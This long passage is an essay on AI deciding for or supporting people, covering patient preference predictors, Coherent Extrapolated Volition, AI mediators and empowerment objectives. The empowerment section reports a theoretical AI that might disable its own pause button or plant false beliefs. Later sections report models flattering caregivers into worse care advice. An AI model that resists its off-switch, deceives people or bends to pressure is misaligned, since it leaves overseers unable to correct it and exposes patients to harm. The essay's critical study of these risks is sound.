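Some readers will object to the comparison because it uses disabled people as a symbol of helplessness in an argument about someone else. Krook gives them reason to object when he writes that people who lost their autonomy to AI would become "something lesser", more akin to slaves. Many people already live under guardianship, and they are not lesser human beings. Where something is wrong with their situation, it is how the law and other people treat them.

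Douglas likewise starts from the common view that adults may exclude some people with cognitive disabilities from politics, and asks whether superior beings could do the same to us. Many disabled people reject that starting point. If they are right, excluding disabled adults is unjust and cannot serve as a precedent for excluding everyone else.

The comparison is easier to defend when it draws on disabled people's own arguments. The Canadian coalition and the International Disability Caucus spent years asking who may decide that a person is incapable, what help that person should get first, and how to tell help from control. Those questions also apply to AI, and using them treats disabled people as experts on guardianship.

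A person under guardianship, however, loses rights that their neighbours keep, and this inequality causes much of the harm. If an AI governed everyone, no human would have lower standing than another, so the argument from discrimination, which has done much to discredit guardianship, would not apply. The case against AI rule would have to rest on the value of self-government and the danger of a ruler nobody can remove.

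## AI that decides as people would have decided

An AI with the final say might be easier to accept if it decided as people would have decided themselves. Human guardians who decide this way follow the standard of substituted judgment, which researchers are already trying to automate for individual patients. Their systems, called preference predictors, estimate which treatment a patient who can no longer decide would have chosen. The first argument for them is that human surrogates do this badly.

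### How often surrogates guess right

Surrogates predict patients' choices correctly about 68 per cent of the time, according to a review of 16 studies. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises the review. Researchers asked patients to imagine being too ill to decide, for example after months in a coma, and to say whether they would want a ventilator, resuscitation or some other treatment. They then asked each patient's surrogate, separately, to predict the answers. The studies included 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 scenarios, most about treatment needed to keep the patient alive.

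Surrogates whom patients had chosen predicted the patients' wishes no better than relatives whom the law would have appointed, and discussing treatment beforehand did not make them more accurate. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites similar findings about discussion. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review that reports a median surrogate accuracy of 71 per cent, includes a 1994 study in which surrogates were markedly more accurate if they had talked with the patient. Surrogates may also be partly predicting what they would want for themselves. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that surrogates' own values and their assumptions about life with dementia seem to influence their recommendations.

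Surrogates can have a high accuracy rate even when they guess poorly. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients imagined having a stroke and said whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug. Their surrogates predicted 192 of the answers correctly, but 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so guessing "yes" every time would have been more accurate. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused. An AI may likewise be right about nearly everyone and wrong about the few patients with unusual wishes, who most need somebody to find out what they want.

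### Predicting from people like the patient

A predictor needs very little information to match surrogates. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler used opinion surveys to write a single rule that took no account of who the patient was. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. On the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 per cent. Both did better than 68 per cent, probably because these scenarios were easier.

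Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, planned a more refined version called the Patient Preference Predictor. It would work in four steps:

1. Researchers survey a representative sample of adults, with 110 to 130 questions each. Some questions cover age, education, religion, health and experience of hospitals. Others cover general goals, such as whether a longer life matters more than a comfortable one.
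2. The same people say whether they would want treatment in various imagined situations. Each situation specifies how impaired the person's mind is, how burdensome the treatment is, what condition it would leave them in, how likely that is and how long it would last.
3. Statisticians work out how the answers vary with people's characteristics.
4. When a patient cannot decide, a clinician enters her characteristics and medical situation, and the model estimates what she would most likely prefer.

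Rid and Wendler give the example of a 57-year-old woman with a college education who is unconscious after a head injury and has almost no chance of recovering her mental abilities. Suppose the model estimates that 80 per cent of similar women would refuse treatment. It will predict refusal for all of them, which will be wrong for one in five, and it does not identify which ones. Rid and Wendler would consult the model only when both the patient's wishes and her medical interests are unclear.

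### A model of one patient

Critics objected that a woman's age and education are not her reasons for accepting or refusing treatment. She may resemble the people who refuse it in every respect the survey covers and still want treatment so she can live until her grandson is born.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed the P4, a system that would learn from the individual. Developers would further train a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on text by or about the patient, such as emails, blog posts, medical records and, with permission, transcripts of conversations with doctors. This fine-tuning makes the model's answers more like the patient's. Developers could give the most relevant text more weight by training on it more often. Doctors would then describe the medical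 situation and ask what the patient would want. The P4 would also estimate how strong and certain her preferences were and how she would want others to decide for her, including how far to involve her family.

The proposal opens with S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stopped at home. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She never made an advance directive, and her husband is sharply at odds with her parents over what she would choose. A population model might predict that most women like S would refuse to be kept alive, while a P4 might predict from her own writing that S would want the feeding to continue.

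A person's old emails may contain nothing about a particular medical choice, so newer work asks people directly. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a system that learns from structured medical dilemmas. The user chooses between goods such as longer life, comfort, independence and sparing her family, and the system tracks how her priorities shift between cases. It then suggests a choice in a new case and shows which values led to it. Agreement between an early prototype and its participants was 86.7 per cent. This figure is hard to interpret because the university's account doesn't give the number of participants or explain how the developers measured agreement. If participants saw the system's suggestion before giving their own view, it may have persuaded some of them to agree.

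Most published results are lower. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) describes the first machine-learning predictor, built from data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of ageing. One version used only demographic data, another used data likely to be in medical records, and a third used more information about the person's preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6 per cent, about the same as a surrogate's. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (Cheng and colleagues) reports 70.5 per cent accuracy for GPT-4, which is now several generations old. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53 per cent with five sample answers to 64 per cent with ten, and levelled off after that.

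The method seems to matter as much as the data. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could predict a person's moral choices after seeing 20 of that person's other choices. The examples hardly improved the predictions. A small neural network trained on the same 20 choices was right 82 per cent of the time in one version of the test and 76 per cent in another. The choices therefore contained enough information about the person, but the language models used it poorly.

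Supporters of the P4 often cite a more impressive result from a study in which scientists at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and used the transcripts to simulate them. The simulations matched the participants' answers 85 per cent as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. If people gave the same answer 80 per cent of the time, such a simulation would match 68 per cent of their original answers. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) says that 85 per cent accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve, but the 85 per cent is not directly comparable with the figure for surrogates. The result does suggest that a long interview reveals a good deal about how someone will choose.

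### When the predictor becomes the decider

Funer and Hempeler describe three roles that Rid and Wendler suggested for a predictor. As a discussion aid, it gives doctors and surrogates a prediction to consider. If the prediction is a weak default, it determines the treatment unless a surrogate objects. If it is a strong default, doctors follow it unless they have a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values.

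Suppose S's husband is her legal surrogate and wants to stop the tube feeding, but the predictor estimates that she would want it to continue. If the predictor is a discussion aid, he can read the estimate, disagree with it and have the feeding stopped. Under a weak default, the feeding continues until he objects, and his objection is enough to stop it. Under a strong default, he must also persuade somebody that the prediction misrepresents her values, and he may have little evidence beyond a few years of marriage and a feeling that he knows her.

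A predictor becomes the decider once its output takes effect without anyone's agreement, by the same test that separates a guardian from a supporter. A strong default gives it that power in most cases, and a weak default does so whenever nobody objects, as when a patient has no family to do so. Funer and Hempeler describe a proposal to go further and hand decisions to an "autonomy algorithm" when a patient has no legally authorised surrogate.

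Even a tool meant only to aid discussion can end up determining the decision. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* raises the possibility that doctors and relatives would be morally or legally obliged to follow a predictor that worked as well as its supporters hope. If the family sued, a doctor could easily defend having followed a confident prediction but would have to explain having ignored one.

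Earp and colleagues want families to be free to ignore the P4 and hospitals to keep people responsible for the decision. They add that relatives who disagree with doctors already have to give reasons. That is true, but a husband will find it harder to argue with a percentage than with a doctor, who can explain herself and change her mind during a conversation. Hospitals could record how often surrogates depart from the prediction to check whether people are still making the decisions. If surrogates almost never depart from it, even when they have information the system lacks, the predictor is deciding for them.

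### A prediction is not a decision

Funer and Hempeler's main objection would apply even to a perfect predictor. They rank predictions and other estimates of a patient's wishes below anything she actually decided, for the same reason Buchanan and Brock give, that a directive is an act and not just evidence of her wishes. In *Personalized patient preference predictors, being-towards-death and human autonomy*, Daus (2025) also disputes that a predictor more accurate than surrogates would better respect patients' autonomy.

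Earp and colleagues agree that respecting autonomy takmore than satisfying preferences. They compare the P4 with current practice, in which a relative usually guesses what the patient would want. This is a good answer to anyone who would ban predictors, since a relative's guess is not the patient's decision either. But the two are not equivalent, because many patients appoint their surrogate, and that appointment is itself the patient's decision.

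Patients could appoint a predictor too. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested that a directive might ask whether the person would rather rely on a surrogate or on the prediction. If S had chosen the predictor, doctors would have her authority to follow it, even though it might sometimes be wrong. But not everyone would choose it. *Patients' priorities for treatment decision making during periods of incapacity* (Rid, Wesley and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey in which patients wanted doctors to follow their preferences, but also wanted to involve their families and spare them distress. No clear majority put any one of these goals first. A woman who cares most about her daughter's peace of mind might want her daughter to decide, even if a computer would predict her wishes more accurately.

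A prediction of a patient's wishes can inform a decision without settling it. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looks at how predictions could improve best-interests decisions. This use suits English law, under which a decision-maker must consider the patient's wishes but need not follow them. A predictor could have helped in the case of David James, whose wishes were only partly clear. A wrong prediction would also do less damage as one consideration among several. But a doctor who disliked an accurate prediction could set it aside for the patient's own good, and critics of the best-interests standard want to take that power away.

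### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalised model cannot add anything. She imagines Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be paralysed if she survived. If Alice had messaged a friend a month earlier that she could think of nothing worse than living like that, her family wouldn't need a model. It would be better to read the message itself, which shows when she wrote it and whether she was joking. If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the model will fill the gap with patterns learned from other people, possibly in Alice's own style, and her family could easily mistake the result for her view.

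In the most realistic case, the evidence conflicts. Alice belonged for years to a church that forbids withdrawing life support, and she often wrote in support of that teaching. Recently she told a close friend that she had begun to doubt it, but she kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared their judgment. A fine-tuned model is likely to reproduce the view she expressed most often, even though she was moving away from it.

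Marchegiani proposes a search tool instead. It would find what Alice wrote on both sides of the question and show each passage with its date and source. Her family and doctors would then weigh the passages themselves. The tool would be easier to check than a P4 but more intrusive, because a search for Alice's views on life support might also reveal messages about an affair to her family.

In reply to similar criticisms, Earp and colleagues say that a P4 could give reasons. For instance, it could cite an email in which a man said he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke. Relatives could then judge whether the email mattered. But a language model can invent a reason or misquote an email, so someone would have to look up the original, as Marchegiani recommends.

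Her dilemma is less convincing when the evidence consists of many small choices. In the kidney experiment, none of a person's 20 answers settled the next case, but together they let a simple model predict it fairly well. Alice's family could not get the same result by reading the answers one at a time. So a predictor may help most where Alice has answered many related questions, and least where developers have only her old emails.

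### Predicting what a patient ought to have chosen

The developers of the P4 also have to decide whether it should predict the choice a patient would actually have made or the one that fits his deeper values. A man who badly wants to live might still refuse an injection he needs because he is terrified of needles. Earp and colleagues would have the P4 recommend the injection, since they want it to predict what fits a patient's deeper values, setting aside irrational fear, weakness of will and passing moods.

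This seems humane, and a sensible relative would probably do the same, but it makes the system much harder to test because researchers measure accuracy by comparing predictions with the answers people give. If the man says he would refuse the injection and the P4 predicts he would accept it, the P4 has either made a mistake or correctly discounted his fear, and researchers cannot tell which from his answer. Accuracy at predicting people's actual choices becomes a less useful measure as the system corrects more of those choices.

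An AI that decides as people would have decided also revives the dispute over who may overrule a person in the name of their own will. Szmukler would let doctors follow a patient's settled values over a present preference, and Flynn would not. An unconscious patient has no present preference to override, but people who are awake and can speak for themselves usually have one.

### Substituted judgment for a species

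Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superintelligent AI, proposed a similar correction for all of humanity. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) describes an AI that acts on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. The AI would act where those wishes agreed. The paper describes what the AI should aim at but leaves open how to program it.

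He wanted to stop programmers from imposing their own values on everyone else and leave room for moral progress. If the Athenians of 400 BC had built a superintelligent AI and fixed their values in it, it might still be protecting slavery. An AI that followed what the Athenians would have wanted after learning and thinking much more might have freed the slaves.

The idea is hard to fault in a simple case. Someone wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows where it is would hand over box B and expect thanks. Yudkowsky recognised that other cases would be harder, and used the word "distance" for how difficult it would be to explain the improved wish to the person as they are now. In the diamond case, the distance is very short. A conclusion that people would reach only after thousands of years of further thought might look monstrous to everyone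 alive, and they would have to take it on trust.

Ordinary substituted judgment relies on views the patient once held. The family of the vegetarian with dementia can remember what she thought about eating meat. Humanity has no earlier, more competent self to consult, so the extrapolation has to invent one, much as the Massachusetts judges had to invent a competent version of Saikewicz, who had never been able to decide. The answer then depends on which improvements the invented self is given. People who knew more about animals might give up meat, while people who thought faster but learned nothing new might only get better at justifying eating it. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want it to. But the AI needs an initial method to find out which method people would want, and somebody has to choose that initial method.

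Living people can at least object, which Saikewicz could not do. This makes the extrapolation easier to correct, provided the AI gives their objections weight. If it treats every objection as a sign that people have not yet thought long enough, they are in the same position as a patient who objects and is told by her surrogate that she would agree if she were well.

Improved selves may still disagree, and Yudkowsky did not want a simple majority vote to decide between them. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might block a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent, and he thought it should be easier to stop the AI from acting than to make it act. This protects minorities, but it works less well when inaction also favours one side. If the countries along a river disagree about sharing its water in a drought and the AI therefore does nothing, the country upstream gets the water.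 Somebody also has to decide whose wishes to include. Yudkowsky started with all living humans, which leaves out animals, future generations and digital minds unless the humans would, on reflection, want to include them.

Nobody has asked humanity whether it wants to authorise the extrapolation. Arguing that people would approve if they knew more relies on the same method that needs approval. A surrogate would be making the same circular argument if he defended his appointment by saying that the patient would have appointed him. A smaller version of the problem could arise with the P4, since it would also be used to predict how a patient wanted others to decide for her, and its prediction might be that she would have wanted them to use a P4.

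Yudkowsky's best reply is that someone may build a superintelligent AI whether or not humanity has agreed on its goals. Any goal would then be imposed on most people, and this one at least gives the programmers no special advantage. Doctors make a similar argument when they operate on an unconscious stranger. They act on what she would probably want because she would die if they waited. But this argument holds only during the emergency, and once she wakes up, they have to ask her. Yudkowsky later advised against giving this goal to the first advanced AI, because it is too complicated to attempt first. He preferred to start with AIs limited to particular tasks, which would leave people time to say what they want.

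### The cancelled election

A much more modest system could raise the same problem. AI can already predict some personal choices outside medicine. Marginal Revolution's *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) quotes a study in which Americans and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read pairs of life stories and said which life they would prefer. The AI's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

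A hypothetical country has a million voters and two candidates, Alvarez and Brandt. A model has done well in trials alongside several real elections. This year it would correctly predict 90 per cent of individual votes and the winner, so the government cancels the election and swears in Alvarez.

A model that predicts 90 per cent of votes correctly can still name the wrong winner. Suppose 520,000 people would have voted for Alvarez and 480,000 for Brandt. If the model misreads 10 per cent of each group, it gives Alvarez 516,000 votes, and she wins. If it misreads 61,000 of her supporters and 39,000 of Brandt's, it is still right about 90 per cent of voters, but it gives Alvarez only 498,000 votes, and Brandt wins. Even when the model names the right winner, the citizens cannot know that it has, because the only complete check would have been the election.

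Even if they could be sure of the result, nobody has chosen Alvarez. The million voters would have given her the right to govern by voting, and they did not vote. People already accept that knowing who would win does not replace an election. In some districts, one party has won for fifty years and everyone knows who will win next, but the authorities still open the polling stations. If they swore in the favourite without a vote, her own supporters would have reason to complain.

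Some people would also have voted in ways the model did not predict. People often make up their minds during a campaign, in arguments with friends or after a bad debate, and they may pay attention only because they will have to choose. If elections stopped, they would have less reason to follow politics, and the model would be predicting choices that they no longer prepared to make. The 100,000 people whose votes it predicted wrongly would have no ballot to correct it with. Voters would also lose their privacy, since a file on how each of them would vote would be very useful to a government that wanted to punish its opponents. Brandt's supporters could not ask to watch officials recount the paper ballots, as the losers of a close election can, and would have to trust the model and whoever ran it.

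A defender of predicted votes could point out that real elections are inaccurate too. Bad weather keeps people at home, some voters misread the ballot, and those who work long shifts or cannot easily leave the house vote less often. A model that counted everyone might come closer to what the whole public wants. This is a serious point, but most of these faults have ordinary remedies, such as postal voting and longer opening hours, that let the missing voters cast their own votes. Some people also choose not to vote, and a predicted vote would take that choice away.

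The defender could keep the polling stations open and use predictions only for people who did not vote. This resembles a weak default, since anyone who objected to their prediction could replace it by voting. It is much better than cancelling the election. But if 400,000 people stayed at home in a close race, their predicted votes could decide it, and the loser would want to know why those predictions should outweigh the ballots people cast.

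The strongest reply is that the voters could authorise the model themselves in a referendum, for one election at a time, after seeing how it had done in trials. Alvarez could then say that the people had chosen the method used to select her, much as a patient might choose a predictor in an advance directive. But her authority would come from the referendum, and the model's accuracy would matter only as a reason to vote for the model. Cancelling the election would also save little, since people would still have to vote each time on whether to use the model again.

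The comparison with medicine is weakest here, because the million voters can say what they want. Doctors turn to a prediction because S cannot tell them what she wants, and they would have no excuse for using one if she woke up and could answer.

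## AI that helps people decide

People who can say what they want may still need help to read a contract, compare two treatments or work out what they think. An AI in the supporter's role would give that help and leave the decision to them, as Ruth does for Daniel.

### Help for one person

*Transforming Perceptions* (Elyoseph, 2025) describes generative AI as a possible "cognitive copilot" for people with cognitive disabilities. It could remind someone of appointments, help with a budget or explain what an angry neighbour probably meant. It could also put a lease into plain language for Daniel and turn his half-finished sentences into an answer the landlord can follow. Ruth already does much of this, but an AI is available at midnight and would not be influenced by her sister, who wants Daniel to stay at home, although the company that sells the AI may have its own interests.

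Elyoseph's article is an argument about what AI could do and reports no trial. It also describes a study in which 56 disabled people, in 19 focus groups, tried a chatbot. The chatbot repeatedly mentioned wheelchairs and often portrayed disabled people as passive, sad and lonely. An AI that applied these stereotypes to Daniel might explain less to him and offer him fewer choices. Elyoseph also hopes AI could help people identify their own emotions and needs. This is riskier than translating a lease, because someone who struggles to describe a feeling may not notice when the AI describes it wrongly.

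AI can also help people plan for serious illness. Funer and Hempeler want developers to put as much effort into this as into predicting patients' wishes. Between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital cannot decide for themselves when an important decision comes up. If a digital tool had helped them record their wishes beforehand, doctors could follow those instead of an estimate of what they would want. Funer and Hempeler concede that many programmes to encourage such planning have attracted few people or led to little reflection.

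*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) tested a planning tool in Singapore. Fifteen people, all aged over forty, told an AI agent about their preferences. They then considered five situations in which their heart might stop, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives arguing over what to do. The participants and the agent agreed about resuscitation 86.7 per cent of the time, which would be 65 of 75 decisions. Ten disagreements are still a lot when the decision is whether to restart someone's heart. The National University of Singapore gives the same figure for what is apparently the same prototype.

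The participants imagined very different roles for the agent. Some wanted it to ask questions that made them think, or to teach them what resuscitation involves. Some wanted it to defend their recorded wishes if their relatives disagreed. Others wanted it to act as their proxy once they could no longer speak, with a human approving its decisions. Six of the fifteen could not name anyone they trusted to be their proxy.

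The same program could therefore start by supporting someone's decisions and later make them as a substitute. If a woman had corrected the program for years and then appointed it in writing, it would have more authority to decide for her than a predictor that her hospital bought after she fell ill. Having a person approve each decision would protect her only if that person knew enough about her to reject a wrong one.

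### Help for a group

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator in a study with 5,734 participants. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how citizens should reason together. It works in five steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
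2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, perhaps 32.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines these predictions as in a ranked-choice election.
4. The members see the leading drafts and rank them for themselves.
5. They criticise the winner in writing, rank a set of revised drafts, and choose between the original winner and the revised one.

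The third step resembles the cancelled election on a small scale, but the predictions only determine which drafts people see. The members still vote, and they can criticise the result. The system influences the choice as Ruth does when she picks three flats out of forty, because nobody can choose a draft that lost the predicted vote. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later article about the system, warns that the predictions may be less accurate for people who do not write in standard English. Their favourite drafts would then reach the group less often.

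Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56 per cent of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. The lead was modest, but the AI took seconds and the human mediators took minutes. Groups that used the AI were less divided afterwards, while groups that talked without a mediator were not. After the round of criticism, the AI's statements gave minority views more than proportional weight.

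Less division is not always an improvement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise agreement may work against real deliberation, and that Habermas did not think discussion should aim at consensus. Farmers and city-dwellers might all endorse a statement about sharing a river fairly and still disagree about how much water each group should get. The mediator can help them find where they agree, but someone still has to decide the allocation.

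*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes an experiment in which people were less willing to join a discussion when told that AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics do not take part, the group that reaches agreement is no longer representative of the public.

An AI can also help people prepare for a discussion without taking part in it. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, ran an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Before the discussion, some talked to a chatbot that helped them examine their own views without pushing them in any direction. Others reflected alone or not at all. Revel scored the discussions on an established index of quality. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had not reflected, and 0.27 higher than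 groups whose members had reflected alone. The average chatbot group did better than about 62 per cent of the groups that had not reflected. The benefit was largest where people disagreed, and they also reported more empathy for those on the other side.

*Habermolt* (2026) takes the opposite approach by having AI representatives deliberate in participants' place. It argues that AI mediators save time for the mediator but not for the participants, who must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Far more people could be represented this way, but they would lose the chance to examine their own views, which seems to be what made Revel's discussions better. Someone who sends an AI representative and never reads the outcome has delegated the decision.

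### Rewarding an AI for what people can do

Developers usually train assistants to complete tasks or to give answers that people rate highly. Some researchers would instead reward an AI for how much people can do after it has helped them, whatever they then choose. They call this empowerment, which they define mathematically.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined empowerment in 2005 as the most information that someone's actions can carry about what happens next:

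E = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

A is the person's action and S′ is the state of the world that follows. H measures uncertainty in bits. H(S′) is the uncertainty about that state before anyone knows the person's action, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once they know it. The maximum is over all the ways the person could assign probabilities to her actions.

Suppose a woman faces a panel with four buttons, each of which opens a different door. Before she presses one, any of the four doors might open, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Once we know which button she pressed, no uncertainty remains, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If the panel is broken and opens a door at random whatever she presses, all 2 bits of uncertainty remain even when we know the button, so her empowerment is 2 − 2 = 0. An AI that repaired the panel would raise her empowerment from 0 to 2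 bits without knowing which door she wanted to open.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, prefer to count the goals a person can reach and how reliably she can reach them. With the settings they suggest, her power is

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

where V(g) is the probability that she achieves goal g if she has that goal, allowing for her mistakes and for what she does not know. If she can enter any of the four rooms for certain, each V is 1, the sum is 4, and her power is again 2 bits. Now give her only two buttons, each of which tosses a coin between two of the doors. She can reach any given room only half the time, so the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1 and her power is 0 bits. Klyubin's measure would still give her 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham's measure is lower because they want the AI to value reliable choices.

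The AI's objective also has to combine the power of different people. The AI tries to minimize the sum of 2^(−W) over everyone, where W is a person's power in bits. If two people have 1 bit each, a single either-or choice, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. Taking the choice away from one of them raises that person's term to 1, so the total will be above 1 however much power the other gains. An AI with this objective would not take away a village's last real choice about its water to give a city a thousand new choices.

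So far, the evidence comes from a very small simulation. In it, a person wanted to reach a square behind a locked door, and a robot did not know which square. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

Heitzig and Potham worked out mathematically how such an AI would behave in other situations. It would offer a person about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably she picks the option that serves her goal and ζ is the exponent in the formula for power, here 2. If β is 2, she would get about six options, and a longer list would confuse her more than it helped. The AI would ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, but it would eventually obey, because she has no real choice if her decision is never carried out.

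Some of the results are worrying. The AI might disable its own pause button if it calculated that people could do much more with its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs made them cooperate better. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's total power. They are clearly undesirable in a supporter. A guardian who refused to leave because his ward would cope worse without him would be reasoning in the same way. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives much of the formula from explicit axioms but leaves larger tests to a companion paper.

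These measures also ignore what people want. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, argue that an AI assists someone only if it helps them pursue plans that matter to them while respecting their basic rights. They think help can otherwise turn into paternalism or domination. Heitzig and Potham reply that an AI would need a much deeper understanding of people to judge which abilities matter, and might get it wrong. An AI that never guesses Daniel's goals avoids getting them wrong, but it might value a hundred unsuitable flats far above the one beside the garage. The UN committee requires supporters to follow the person's will, so an AI supporter would at some point have to ask Daniel what he wants.

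*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code. Programmers often complain that such assistants write a large block of code based on a wrong assumption. The researchers trained theirs to write the obvious part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. They used a language model to estimate how probable each continuation was, and kept the longest stretch whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the next four words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.7. The combined probability is about 0.77 for the first three words and 0.23 for all four, so the assistant learns to stop after three.

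Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an ordinary one without knowing which was which, and 78 per cent said they preferred the new one. It made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, against 333), and they were about half as long. The programmers accepted 8.08 per cent of its suggestions, against 6.18 per cent of the ordinary assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted.

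The method works for code because predictable code is usually unimportant, but outside programming a predictable choice can matter a great deal. If Daniel nearly always agrees with Ruth, his next "yes" is easy to predict, and an assistant trained this way would write it for him.

### Today's assistants as supporters

Ordinary chatbots meet some of the UN committee's conditions for supporters. Most people can choose which one they use, and switching to another is easier than finding another relative who can help. But when a hospital or an employer adopts a system, patients and staff may have no say and may not know about it.

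Most users can also refuse help easily by closing the window, but this is harder for people who have come to depend on it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that some users of the chatbot Claude asked it whether to shower or eat first, and worried about running out of messages. They are free to leave, but leaving is hard, just as it is hard for Daniel to dismiss Ruth when she is the only person who can drive him to work.

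Outsiders have a much harder time challenging an AI than a human supporter. A landlord who suspects Ruth of answering for Daniel can have someone else ask Daniel the same question. But if Daniel worked out his answer with a chatbot the night before, the landlord sees only the answer. Even a friend who read the whole conversation might not notice what the chatbot had left out.

Loyalty to the person's will is easier to test, and the results are poor. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested four models, all since superseded, on a cancer case and a heart case. Each case was presented with statements of the patient's values, for example that quality of life mattered more than length of life. The models rated the aggressiveness of the treatment they recommended from 1 to 5. All four acknowledged the patient's values every time, but on average their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points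 out of a possible 4. When a statement clearly called for more or less treatment, the ratings moved in the right direction 62.5 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

When no values were stated, one model averaged 3.5 and two others averaged 2.0, so a hospital's choice of model could change the advice more than a patient's values typically did. But this evidence comes from only two cases, and sometimes values should change the advice only slightly. For example, a patient's worries about cost may not affect how urgently his heart needs treatment.

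An AI can also follow the wrong person's wishes. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 450 cases built from clinical guidance about older adults, children and animals. Another AI played a caregiver who kept asking for worse care than the guidance recommended. Among cases in which a model had first given appropriate advice, the share in which it switched to inappropriate advice within five exchanges was 10.0 to 51.1 percentage points higher than when the caregiver expressed no preference. Claude Sonnet 5 had switched in 42.0 per cent of cases after one follow-up message and in 70.2 per cent by the fifth exchange.

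In the cases about older adults, the models asked about the patient's wishes, or suggested that the caregiver ask, in only 12.6 per cent of their first inappropriate answers. They also gave in to caregivers about as often as to patients. If an older woman prefers the worse treatment, a good supporter may have to help her get it after telling her plainly why doctors advise against it, but her son's preference has no such authority.

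The true effect may be smaller, because the conversations were artificial and an AI judged the answers. On a sample that two medical trainees also reviewed, the caregiver's preference increased switching by 46.7 points according to the AI judge's ratings, but by 20.0 and 16.7 points according to the trainees'. In the cases about children, telling the models to put the patient's care first helped somewhat. It cut Claude Sonnet 5's rate of switching from 56.7 to 42.1 per cent when the caregiver also used tactics such as emotional pressure.

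Giving an AI more information about the user can make it too agreeable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on messages designed to elicit agreement when it was inappropriate. Placing a profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. This makes AI supporters harder to design, because they have to know people well to help them.

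### Dependence and skill

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation might leave people with false beliefs, or that people were handing over moral judgments or decisions that ought to express their own values. The most common severe risk was that of false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. If people held 100 million such conversations a day, about 76,000 would carry that risk.

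The risks depended heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Some users asked for complete romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them, and apparently sent them unchanged. A few came back and expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". In these conversations, users usually asked Claude to tell them what to do and accepted the answer without pushing back.

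These estimates are rough. Another Claude model rated the conversations, and its ratings were within one severity level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The researchers also could not see what most people did afterwards. They may have missed some serious harm, since someone who acts on a false belief may never discover the mistake.

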